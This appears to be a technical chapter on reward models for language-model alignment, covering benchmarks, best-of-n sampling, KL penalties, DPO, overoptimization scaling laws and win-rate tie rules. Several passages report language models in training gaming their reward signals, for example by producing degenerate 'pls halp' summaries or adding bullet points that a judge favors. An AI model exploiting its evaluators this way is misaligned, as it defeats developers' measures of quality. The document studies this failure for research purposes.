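The domains differ in what makes a response wrong. The last column gives the results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest average (84.1%) of the models Malik and colleagues list.

| Domain | Prompts | Wrong responses | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contain factual errors | 84.6% |
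| Precise instruction following | 160 | Break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3% |
| Math | 183 | Reach a wrong result | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | Comply where the model should at least partly refuse | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | Miss the point of the request | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Are wrong, while several others are right | 81.2% |

The Ties domain tests for the problem that dropping tied pairs can cause. For example, one prompt asks for a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct color above every wrong one and give the correct colors similar scores. If "red" gets 2.0, "green" 1.8 and "brown" −1.0, the gap of 2.8 between "green" and "brown" is much larger than the gap of 0.2 between "red" and "green". If the gap between the two correct colors were the larger one, training would mostly teach the language model to say "red".

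A reward model's scores depend heavily on the language model it is built on. When Malik and colleagues used the same preference data for each, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 72.8%, and one built on the version without post-training averaged 64.9%. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, reached 71.6% in the math domain and beat models ten times their size.

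Training on preferences also seems to matter a great deal for small models. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) prompted 13 ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters to judge the responses in four of the domains. The models averaged between 17% and 21%, depending on the protocol, which is worse than guessing. The leading trained model, also with 8 billion parameters, averages 82% in the same domains. The 512-token limit on each judgment may explain part of the difference.

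RewardBench 2 was still in use in mid-2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) compared judges on it. Its easier, pairwise form no longer separates models well. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges on pairs from the benchmark. Most scored around 90%, including some that did much worse on other measures. Newer benchmarks tend to cover what general ones leave out. For example, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of particular users.

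### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model

Developers use benchmarks to compare reward models without training a language model with each one. This works only if a more accurate reward model also produces a better aligned model.

There is good evidence that a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it works in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used a fine-tuned starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's average on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its selections was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The benchmark and best-of-n sampling are similar tasks, since both require finding the best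 response in a list. The team deliberately chose a fairly weak starting model because stronger ones got most of their 16 responses right, which left few wrong responses for the reward models to avoid. The correlation could be lower for a strong starting model.

The results were different with reinforcement learning. The team trained the same starting model 17 times, each time with a different reward model, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very poor reward models, some of which had learned from deliberately reversed preferences, gave worse results than the rest. But decent and good ones, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all raised its average to roughly the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with similar data.

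Those reward models came from the same family as the starting model and had learned from similar prompts. Results dropped sharply when the team used reward models built on a different version of Llama or trained on other prompts, even though these models scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling. The team therefore advises developers to apply the training recipe of a top-ranked reward model to their own starting model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

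Other studies also found weak links between accuracy and the results of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse language models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%.

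Lai and colleagues compared two judges that write out their reasoning before they choose a response, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The judges had accuracies of 87.9% and 88.5% on pairs from RewardBench 2, and they were also less than a point apart on two other benchmarks. They used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

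One possible cause is that RRM-32B more often picked the right response for a bad reason, such as the presence of bullet points. Among the RewardBench 2 pairs that each judge got right, another model found that RRM-32B's stated reasons did not match a reference explanation in 37% of cases, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. If a judge favors bullet points, a language model in training can exploit this by adding them to everything. However, the comparison includes only two judges, so other differences between them could be the cause.

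Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives good responses 0.01 and bad ones −0.01 is as accurate as one that gives them 1 and −1, but it provides a much weaker signal for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues for looking beyond accuracy, and Malik and colleagues cite its finding that the spread of a reward model's scores on the language model's own responses also affects training.

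Instead of testing a reward model on pairs, Huo and colleagues freeze it and train a simple classifier on its internal list of numbers to predict, for example, whether a response is harmful, slightly harmful or harmless. If the classifier succeeds, the reward model must represent that quality in some form. Across ten reward models, the classifier's accuracy on each quality correlated above 0.8 with the win rate of the language model after PPO. But the ten differed only in how much data they were trained on and which of two Llama models they were built on, so the result may not hold for a more varied group.

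Several of these papers present a new benchmark and report that it predicts training results better than older ones. Such claims need independent confirmation because, as Malik and colleagues note, the correlation depends on which tests of the trained model the researchers choose. Benchmarks are most safely used to rule out poor reward models. Developers still need to train with the good ones to choose among them.

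### Why a reward model ages

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses. During reinforcement learning, the responses change, and the reward model has to score text that looks less and less like its training data.

Suppose an explanation's quality rises with length up to 200 words and then falls. The starting model writes 50 to 150 words, so the critic usually ranks the longer response higher. The reward model learns that longer is better, which is accurate for those responses. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward 400-word explanations, which the reward model scores highest. More rankings of short explanations would not correct this mistake.

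*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a general version of this argument. No reward model can represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in the data. The best approximation for the starting model's responses is generally not the best one for its responses after training has changed it. Standard training may therefore miss the best language model even with unlimited data, which Ackermann and colleagues see as a cause of over-optimization.

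The direct remedy is to collect new verdicts on the current model's responses, which is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old verdicts but give more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l)}$$

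where $\pi_{\text{now}}$ and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ are the probabilities of a response under the current and the starting model. If training has tripled the probability of one response and doubled that of the other, the pair counts six times. If it has halved both, the pair counts a quarter.

Weights for real responses can become extreme. If each token in a 100-token response becomes 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 130 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 17,000. A few pairs would then dominate the training. The team prevents this by flattening the weights, mainly by raising them to the power of 0.001, which would turn 17,000 into 1.01. The correction in the language experiments is therefore much weaker than the original formula would give.

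The method alternates between training the language model on 100,000 samples and retraining the reward model with the new weights. After each retraining, Ackermann and colleagues also change the KL penalty so that it ties the language model to its own latest version instead of the starting model.

They tested the method on Reddit summaries, using a large reward model in place of people as both critic and judge. Before reinforcement learning, a model with 1 billion parameters had a win rate of 17.8% against the dataset's reference summaries. Standard PPO raised this to 62.9%, and the new method with two retrainings raised it to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. The gains were smaller on a dataset of chatbot requests, about 3 points for each of two models. When GPT-4.1 nano was the critic and judge for the summaries, the win rate was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with the new method.

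Much of the improvement may come from the changed KL penalty rather than the reweighted reward model. In a separate experiment with a single run per method, standard PPO reached 59.6%. Changing only the KL penalty, while keeping the old reward model, raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The reweighting accounts for about 4 of the 12 points, but this estimate is uncertain because results in the main experiment varied by 2 or 3 points between runs.

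Reweighting also cannot supply information that the old data lack. If no critic ranked a 400-word explanation, the data contain no pair with one to weight more heavily. The method also requires the starting model's probability for every response in the data, so developers cannot readily use it on a dataset that pools responses from many models.

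## How reward scores change the model, and when they stop helping

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both use reward scores to improve a model's responses. Both usually work at first, but the responses can get worse if developers optimize the score too much.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the developers draw n independent responses from the starting model with the same settings and show the user the one that the reward model scores highest.

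A short argument gives the ideal win rate of this system over a single response from the same starting model. Take n = 4 and draw five responses, four for the reward model to choose from and one as the opponent. All five come from the same source, so each has a one-in-five chance of being the best. The opponent wins only if it is the best of the five. Otherwise the best response is among the other four, and the reward model picks it. The win rate is therefore 4/5, and for any n it is

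$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This holds only if the judge ranks responses in exactly the same order as the reward model and no two responses tie.

| n | Ideal win rate | KL divergence from the starting model, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |

Going from 4 to 16 responses adds 14 points to the win rate. Going from 16 to 64 again quadruples the compute but adds only about 4 points.

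Real judges do not fully agree with the reward model. If the reward score equals the judge's view of quality plus random noise, and the two are normally distributed with the same variance, best-of-64 wins about 90% of the time instead of 98.5%. The formula also assumes that the opponent is the starting model, but Bansal and colleagues compared best-of-64 sampling from Alpaca-7B with the stronger DaVinci-003.

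### How far best-of-n moves from the starting model

The KL divergences in the table come from a similar calculation. Give each response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting model's responses that score lower. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response by $n u^{n-1}$, because any of the n draws could produce it and the other n − 1 must all score lower. With n = 4, the very best response becomes four times as likely and the median response half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

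$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves both formulas as exact equalities, which require that the starting model never gives the same response twice. A real model sometimes does, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formulas are upper bounds.

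The counterexample is a model with only two answers, equally likely, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it. As n grows, the KL divergence rises toward ln 2, or about 0.69, but the formula gives 3.17 for n = 64. The win rate cannot exceed 75%, because the reference model also gives the better answer half the time, and those ties count as half a win each.

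The error is tiny when the starting model has many possible responses. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ and the win rate by at most (n − 1)δ/2. For n = 64 and a δ of one in a million, these limits are 0.008 for the divergence and 0.003 percentage points for the win rate. But when Beirami and colleagues tried prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" on Google's Gemma 9B, the KL formula gave a value that was clearly too high at n = 20.

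They also analyzed an alternative in which developers keep drawing responses until one scores above a threshold. If a quarter of responses pass, this takes four draws on average and gives a win rate of 87.5%, compared with 80% for best-of-4, but its KL divergence is 1.39, compared with 0.64. With a threshold low enough to match best-of-4's divergence, the win rate would be only 74%. Best-of-n is thus the better choice for developers who want to stay close to the starting model.

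The main drawback of best-of-n sampling is that every response takes n times as much computation to generate. Developers can avoid this by training the model to imitate the responses that best-of-n selects, as Meta did for Llama 2.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

After reinforcement learning, the model needs to write only one response per prompt. Training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

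$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward score of the model's responses to prompt $x$. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model, multiplied by a *penalty weight* β that the developers choose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the model usually receives the reward score at the end of the response, while the penalty applies to each token. The penalty for a token is β times its log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability under the starting model, with the subtraction done first.

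The penalty keeps responses close to those the reward model learned from. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the penalty also discourages the model from giving the same kind of response every time. Researchers treat a small divergence as a sign that the model has kept its other abilities.

The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

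Each response's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the moon illusion example, the model explains the illusion correctly 60% of the time and wrongly 40% of the time. The correct explanation has a reward score of 1.4, and the wrong one has a score of −0.2.

| Penalty weight β | Probability of the correct answer | KL divergence |
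|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 0 |
| 4 | 69% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 0.40 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 100% | Close to 0.51 |

The model barely changes when β is large, but as β shrinks, the highest-scoring response gets nearly all the probability. If the reward model had swapped the two scores, a small β would make the wrong answer almost certain. Under this formula, a response that has zero probability under the starting model can never appear, however high its score.

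Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, connect this objective to win rates. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that one response beats the other. Raising the average reward therefore raises the average log-odds of beating any fixed opponent. In practice, training may not get close to the best solution. In their experiments, methods that optimize a win rate did worse than the theory suggested, and how well the optimization worked mattered more than which version of the objective the methods used. They advise developers to repeat such training with several random seeds.

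### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023, derived its loss from the formula for the best solution. Solving that formula for $r$ gives $\beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{start}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put this expression into the ranking loss in place of the reward scores:

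$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Lowering this loss makes the preferred response $y_w$ more likely relative to the rejected one $y_l$, measured against the starting model. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning because the model does not have to generate responses during training. But Zhang and Ranganath prove that a lower DPO loss does not always mean a higher win rate. They recommend saving several versions of the model during training and choosing among them by win rate.

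### The Reddit summaries of 2020

The summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues was an early, detailed test of the whole pipeline. It showed both the benefits of reward scores and what happens when training relies on them too much. The team collected 123,169 Reddit posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens written by the posters themselves. More than half the posts came from a forum about relationships. The starting models, which were similar to GPT-3 and had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, learned to imitate these summaries through supervised fine-tuning.

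Labelers then compared pairs of summaries from several models and from the original authors. Before seeing a post, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which helped them notice ambiguities. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The team released 64,832 comparisons and trained reward models on them. It used PPO to train each language model against a reward model of the same size, with a penalty weight of 0.05.

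In the final test, labelers compared the models' summaries with those written by the original authors. They preferred the summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time, and those from a supervised model with 13 billion parameters 43% of the time. The larger feedback model did better still. Labelers gave 45% of its summaries the top rating of 7, compared with 23% of the human-written ones and 20% of those from a supervised model of the same size.

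Part of the improvement came from length, because the feedback models wrote longer summaries and labelers tended to prefer these. To estimate the effect, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted labelers' choices from which models had written the summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to calculate the preference between summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the feedback models' win rates by about 5 points, leaving the larger model at about 65%. Length explained about a third of the larger model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

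The study did not test whether comparisons were the best use of the labelers' time. A fair test would have needed a supervised model trained on new human-written summaries that took as much work to produce as the comparisons, but the team could not afford this.

### What the reward model got wrong

The team also looked for errors in the reward model by having labelers make small edits that improved existing summaries. When an edit made the summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 89% of the time, as often as people preferred it. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it about 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, or 66.0% according to a table in the appendix. The reward model was therefore more biased toward longer summaries than the people it learned from.

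The reward models had other weaknesses too. The larger one scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a good summary usually raised its score from the smaller one, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far models can be optimized against a reward model before its scores stop being reliable. They trained models against an earlier version of the small reward model, using penalty weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, which led to KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. Labelers compared the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more, they fell short of the quality that the reward model predicted, and then got worse. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries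 that labelers liked less.

At a divergence of 250, the summaries were barely English. One post was about a replacement worker who watched Netflix all day, and the model's summary began, "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Summaries of unrelated posts followed nearly the same pattern, and many ended with "pls halp." The summaries still conveyed the rough gist. The pleas for help may reflect the same flaw as the high scores for "What should I do?", since many posts in the data ask for advice.

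Best-of-n went through similar stages at much smaller KL divergences. Even best-of-512 has a KL divergence of only 5.2. When best-of-n and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers judged the summaries to be of similar quality, although the PPO model had moved further from the starting model.

### The shape of the decline

Measuring this decline precisely would take a very large number of human judgments. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model instead of human labelers. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and treated the gold model's scores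 as the true measure of its responses' quality.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, and two simple formulas fit the results. Both use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting model's gold score to zero:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the initial gain and $b$ the strength of over-optimization. Both values differ between the two methods and between reward models. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.2, the peak would come at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. Developers who draw 16 or 64 responses would not reach it. With a worse reward model, the peak would come sooner.

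Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt. They then drew up to 60,000 per prompt, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original results alone.

Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data helped a great deal, but repeating the same data four times did not. A larger language model had a higher gold score before optimization and gained less from it, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

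Random noise in the reward model cannot fully explain the decline. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance, each point gained on the proxy adds half a point of true quality on average. Quality then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it doesn't fall. Something else must contribute to the decline, such as systematic errors on unusual responses. For example, a reward model that learned from short explanations that longer ones are better would overrate very long ones.

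DPO can also over-optimize, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by the win rate over human-written responses, as judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the training loss did not prevent the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

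All of these curves depend on having a better judge than the reward model. Gold scores are easy to collect because they come from another model, but that model makes errors too, and whatever it scores highly counts as good in these experiments.

### Whether a KL penalty prevents over-optimization

A strong enough KL penalty prevents over-optimization by keeping the model from changing at all. A penalty is more useful if it also improves responses at a given divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found no such benefit, since the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. It made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. They cautioned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

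More recent work has also found the penalty unreliable. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B with rewards from a judge built on Qwen3-14B, which gave verdicts without reasoning first. The researchers tried penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and measured true quality with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. With every weight, the language model learned to exploit the judge in similar ways. A higher weight might have prevented this, but the experiment does not show how much improvement would have remained.

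A penalty can also hold back useful changes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which an automatic check, instead of a reward model, determines which responses earn a reward, and some wrong responses pass. In one setting, training with little or no penalty made such responses less common than at the start. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty pulls the model back toward the starting model's mix of good and bad responses, which helps only if training would otherwise make the mix worse.

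A KL penalty is therefore best thought of as a limit on how much the model changes. The right limit depends on how reliable the reward model is. Developers cannot find that limit from the reward score, which keeps rising after quality has started to fall, so they have to check samples with a separate judge during training.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that the models make different mistakes. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, or lowering the average when the reward models disagree.

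Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and another 4.0, 3.8 and −0.9. The second response has the higher average, 2.3 against 2.0. But its lowest score is −0.9, against 1.9 for the first, so the worst-case rule picks the first response. Subtracting a tenth of the variance also favors the first response, because the second one's score drops to about 1.8. Both rules protect against a response that two reward models score too high but the third does not. They can also reject a good response that one reward model scores too low.

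Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried ensembles whose members share most of one model but have their own final layers. According to *UMM-RM*, small trainable additions throughout the model protected better against exploitation than separate final layers in an earlier comparison. Developers can also average the weights of several reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model.

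Ensembles have some theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model's scores are close enough to the true reward on the starting model's responses, the gains from training on those scores carry over to true quality. Averaging scores from several reward models can bring them closer to the true reward by canceling errors that differ between the models.

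Averaging reward models does not cancel the errors they share. If five reward models have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the variance of the error by 40%. Adding more such models cannot reduce it by more than half. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews experiments consistent with this. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. But even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate exploitation, because every member made some of the same mistakes.

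Disagreement between reward models is also an imperfect warning sign. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which using the ensemble's uncertainty to choose new examples to label worked no better than choosing them at random. If the critic who supplied the training data favored long responses, all the reward models have probably learned to score them higher. Their scores for a needlessly long response would then agree, and even the lowest would be too high.

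## How a win rate against a reference is computed

A win rate is the probability that a judge prefers the aligned model's response to the reference model's on a random prompt. It is an average over the prompts, the aligned model's responses and the reference model's responses:

$$W = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0}\left[P(y \text{ over } y_0 \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response from the aligned model $\pi$, $y_0$ is a response from the reference model $\pi_0$, and $P$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y$.

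Suppose the only prompt is the one about the moon illusion. The aligned model explains the illusion correctly 90% of the time and the reference model 60% of the time. The judge prefers a correct explanation to a wrong one 83% of the time, and chooses at random if both are correct or both are wrong.

| Aligned model | Reference model | How often | Judge prefers aligned model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
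| Correct | Correct | 54% | 50% | 27.0% |
| Correct | Wrong | 36% | 83% | 29.9% |
| Wrong | Correct | 6% | 17% | 1.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4% | 50% | 2.0% |

The contributions add up to a win rate of about 60%. Even a model that always gave the correct explanation would win only 63% of the time, because the reference model is often correct too and the judge sometimes makes mistakes.

### From prompts to verdicts

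Developers estimate this average from a sample of new prompts that resemble the requests they care about. Each model generates one response per prompt, using the settings users would get. A single response may be unusually good or bad for that model, but these variations average out over many prompts. If developers drew four responses from the aligned model and submitted the best, they would be measuring best-of-4 sampling instead.

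The judge does not know which model wrote which response. Developers often show each pair in both orders to offset position bias, as they do with AI critics.

Suppose a judge compares the two models' responses to 100 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. It prefers the aligned model's response in both orders on 45 prompts and the reference model's in both orders on 30. On the other 25, it picks whichever response comes first. The aligned model would win 45% of the comparisons if its response always came second and 70% if it always came first. The average over both orders is 57.5%. Choosing the order at random for each prompt gives the same result on average with half as many verdicts, but with more noise.

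Some evaluations do not balance the order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) always shows the judge the reference answer first. With a judge like the one in the example, this lowers every model's win rate, and the drop is largest for models with many order-dependent verdicts.

Judges also sometimes reply in a form that the scoring program cannot read. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, repeats the query once and records a tie if the second reply is also unreadable.

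### Tie rules

Developers usually count order-dependent verdicts, such as the 25 in the example, as ties. The table shows how three tie rules affect this result and that of another model, which has 58 wins, 41 losses and one tie against the same reference model.

| Rule | 45 wins, 30 losses, 25 ties | 58 wins, 41 losses, 1 tie |
|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as half a win | 57.5% | 58.5% |
| Ties are discarded | 60.0% | 58.6% |
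| Only clear wins count | 45.0% | 58.0% |

The model with 25 ties ranks higher if developers discard ties, but lower under the other two rules. If only clear wins count, a model can lead the reference with a win rate below 50%. In the first comparison, the aligned model would win 45% of the time and the reference model 30%, a lead of 15 points.

Recent papers differ in how they count ties. *LaoBench* counts a tie as half a win, which *Pinned and Still Unstable* describes as the convention of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents, counts a tie as a win for neither side. This rule makes little difference to its results, because after the agents' scores are rounded to three decimals, only 4 of 168 pairs tie on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on the other. The rule would have mattered more if the paper had not excluded a task on which five entries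 scored a perfect 1.000, which would have added ten ties.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, discards ties in an analysis of human votes. This makes a lead look larger. If a share $t$ of the verdicts are ties, then

$$W_{\text{half}} - 50\% = (1 - t)\,(W_{\text{discard}} - 50\%)$$

In the example, a lead of 10 points over an even result shrinks to 7.5 points when each tie counts as half a win. Lee checked the effect on pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes. At the tenth percentile, where the two models are nearly equal, the lead was 13.3 points without ties, 10.5 points with ties counted as half a win, and 9.3 points with ties counted against one of the models. Smaller leads take more judgments to detect.

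Some scoring rules differ in more than how they count ties. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) subtract losses from wins, divide by the number of prompts and add 1. For the example, this gives 1.15, which is twice the win rate with ties counted as half a win. One of their models scored 1.215 against a reference model fine-tuned on ten times as much data. They describe this as an improvement of 21.5%, but it corresponds to a win rate of 60.75%. They also count a response as the winner if it is no worse in either order, so one win and one tie make a full win, whereas averaging the two orders would give 0.75.

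The judge in *Before the Action* (2026) can call a response significantly better (1 win), better (0.75), about equal (0.5), worse (0.25) or significantly worse (0). A model whose responses were all judged "better" would score 75%.

### What a tie can mean

Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that the two responses are equally good. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) distinguishes ties between equally good responses from ties where the difference is so small that people disagree about it too, and from ties where the judge missed a real difference.

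Instructions to a judge can make it miss real differences between responses. Zhao and colleagues built 100 pairs in which both responses reached the correct answer, but one left out a necessary step and displayed citations. Two annotators both preferred the complete response in 91 pairs. When language models judging the pairs were told more strictly to ignore citations, they stopped favoring responses that displayed them. But they also began to call ties on pairs with a real difference, even though they still chose correct answers over wrong ones at least 93% of the time. A stricter judge prompt can therefore lower a win rate that counts only clear wins, even if the responses don't change.

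Ties are also common when a judge rates each response separately and developers count the higher rating as a win. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 different scores. Scoring the responses separately produced ties in 59.8% of pairs, compared with 3.9% when the judge compared the same pairs directly.

Verdicts can also often depend on the order in which the two texts are shown. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), language models decided which of two texts was more relevant to a search query, and between about 24% and more than 45% of their verdicts changed when the order did. Gemma, one of the models, was right on 50% of all pairs, but on 89% of those where its verdict stayed the same.

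*TrustJudge* (2025) proposes ways to settle such cases instead of calling a tie. One is to add up the probabilities that the judge assigns to each verdict over both orders. Suppose the judge assigns 97% to response A when A comes first and 96% to response B when B comes first. The totals are 1.01 for A and 0.99 for B, so A wins, but the margin is little evidence that A is better. Margins this small may be common, because the models' confidence was above 95% in both orders on about three quarters of the contradictory pairs in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*.

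Ties can also reflect the prompt. If both models correctly name the capital of France, we learn little about which is better at harder tasks. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examines three datasets of human comparisons between chatbots, in which 30–40% of the contests were ties. Ties were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy prompts, and also on prompts with an objective answer. Ignoring ties when updating the models' scores made predictions of other results 1–3% more accurate. However, Lee found that ties were also more common between evenly matched models, with a median tie rate of 21.1% for the closest pairs and 11.4% for all pairs. A tie may therefore be evidence that two models are close, or only that the prompt was easy. If developers report wins, losses and ties separately, readers can treat ties in whichever way suits their question.

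### Win rate and average score difference

If the judge rates responses, developers can also compare the models' average ratings. Suppose the aligned model wins on 60% of prompts by 1 point and loses on 40% by 3 points. Its win rate is 60%, but its mean difference from the reference model is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$$

The win rate shows which model is more likely to give the better response to the next request, while the mean difference measures how much quality users gain or lose per request by switching models. Someone choosing a model to suggest birthday messages may care only about the win rate. For medical advice, the mean difference is more informative because a few very bad responses can outweigh many small improvements.

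But the mean difference is meaningful only if a gap of 3 points matters three times as much as a gap of 1. Suppose the ratings in the example are 5 against 4 on the prompts that the aligned model wins, and 4 against 7 on those it loses. Another judge might put all the responses in the same order but use ratings of 3, 6 and 7 instead of 4, 5 and 7. The aligned model then wins by 3 points and loses by 4, so the mean difference is +0.2, but the win rate is still 60%.

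The five-level verdicts in *Before the Action* are a compromise between the two measures. If the wins in the example count as "better" and the losses as "significantly worse", the aligned model scores 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. Like the mean difference, this score favors the reference model, but how strongly depends on the decision to count a slight win as 0.75.

### Why preference data lead to a win rate

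Zhang and Ranganath asked which ways of evaluating a model depend only on preference data, without further assumptions. They set two conditions.

*Preference-consistency* covers the simplest case, with one prompt and one possible response from each model. It requires the evaluation to be a strictly increasing function $h$ of the probability that the judge prefers the aligned model's response, though not necessarily equal to that probability.

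*Prevalence-consistency* requires the evaluation to weight each response by how often the model gives it. If a model behaves like model A 70% of the time and like model B 30% of the time, its evaluation must be 0.7 times A's plus 0.3 times B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of reference models.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that an evaluation meets both conditions if and only if it has the form

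$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0}\left[h\big(P(y \text{ over } y_0 \mid x)\big)\right]$$
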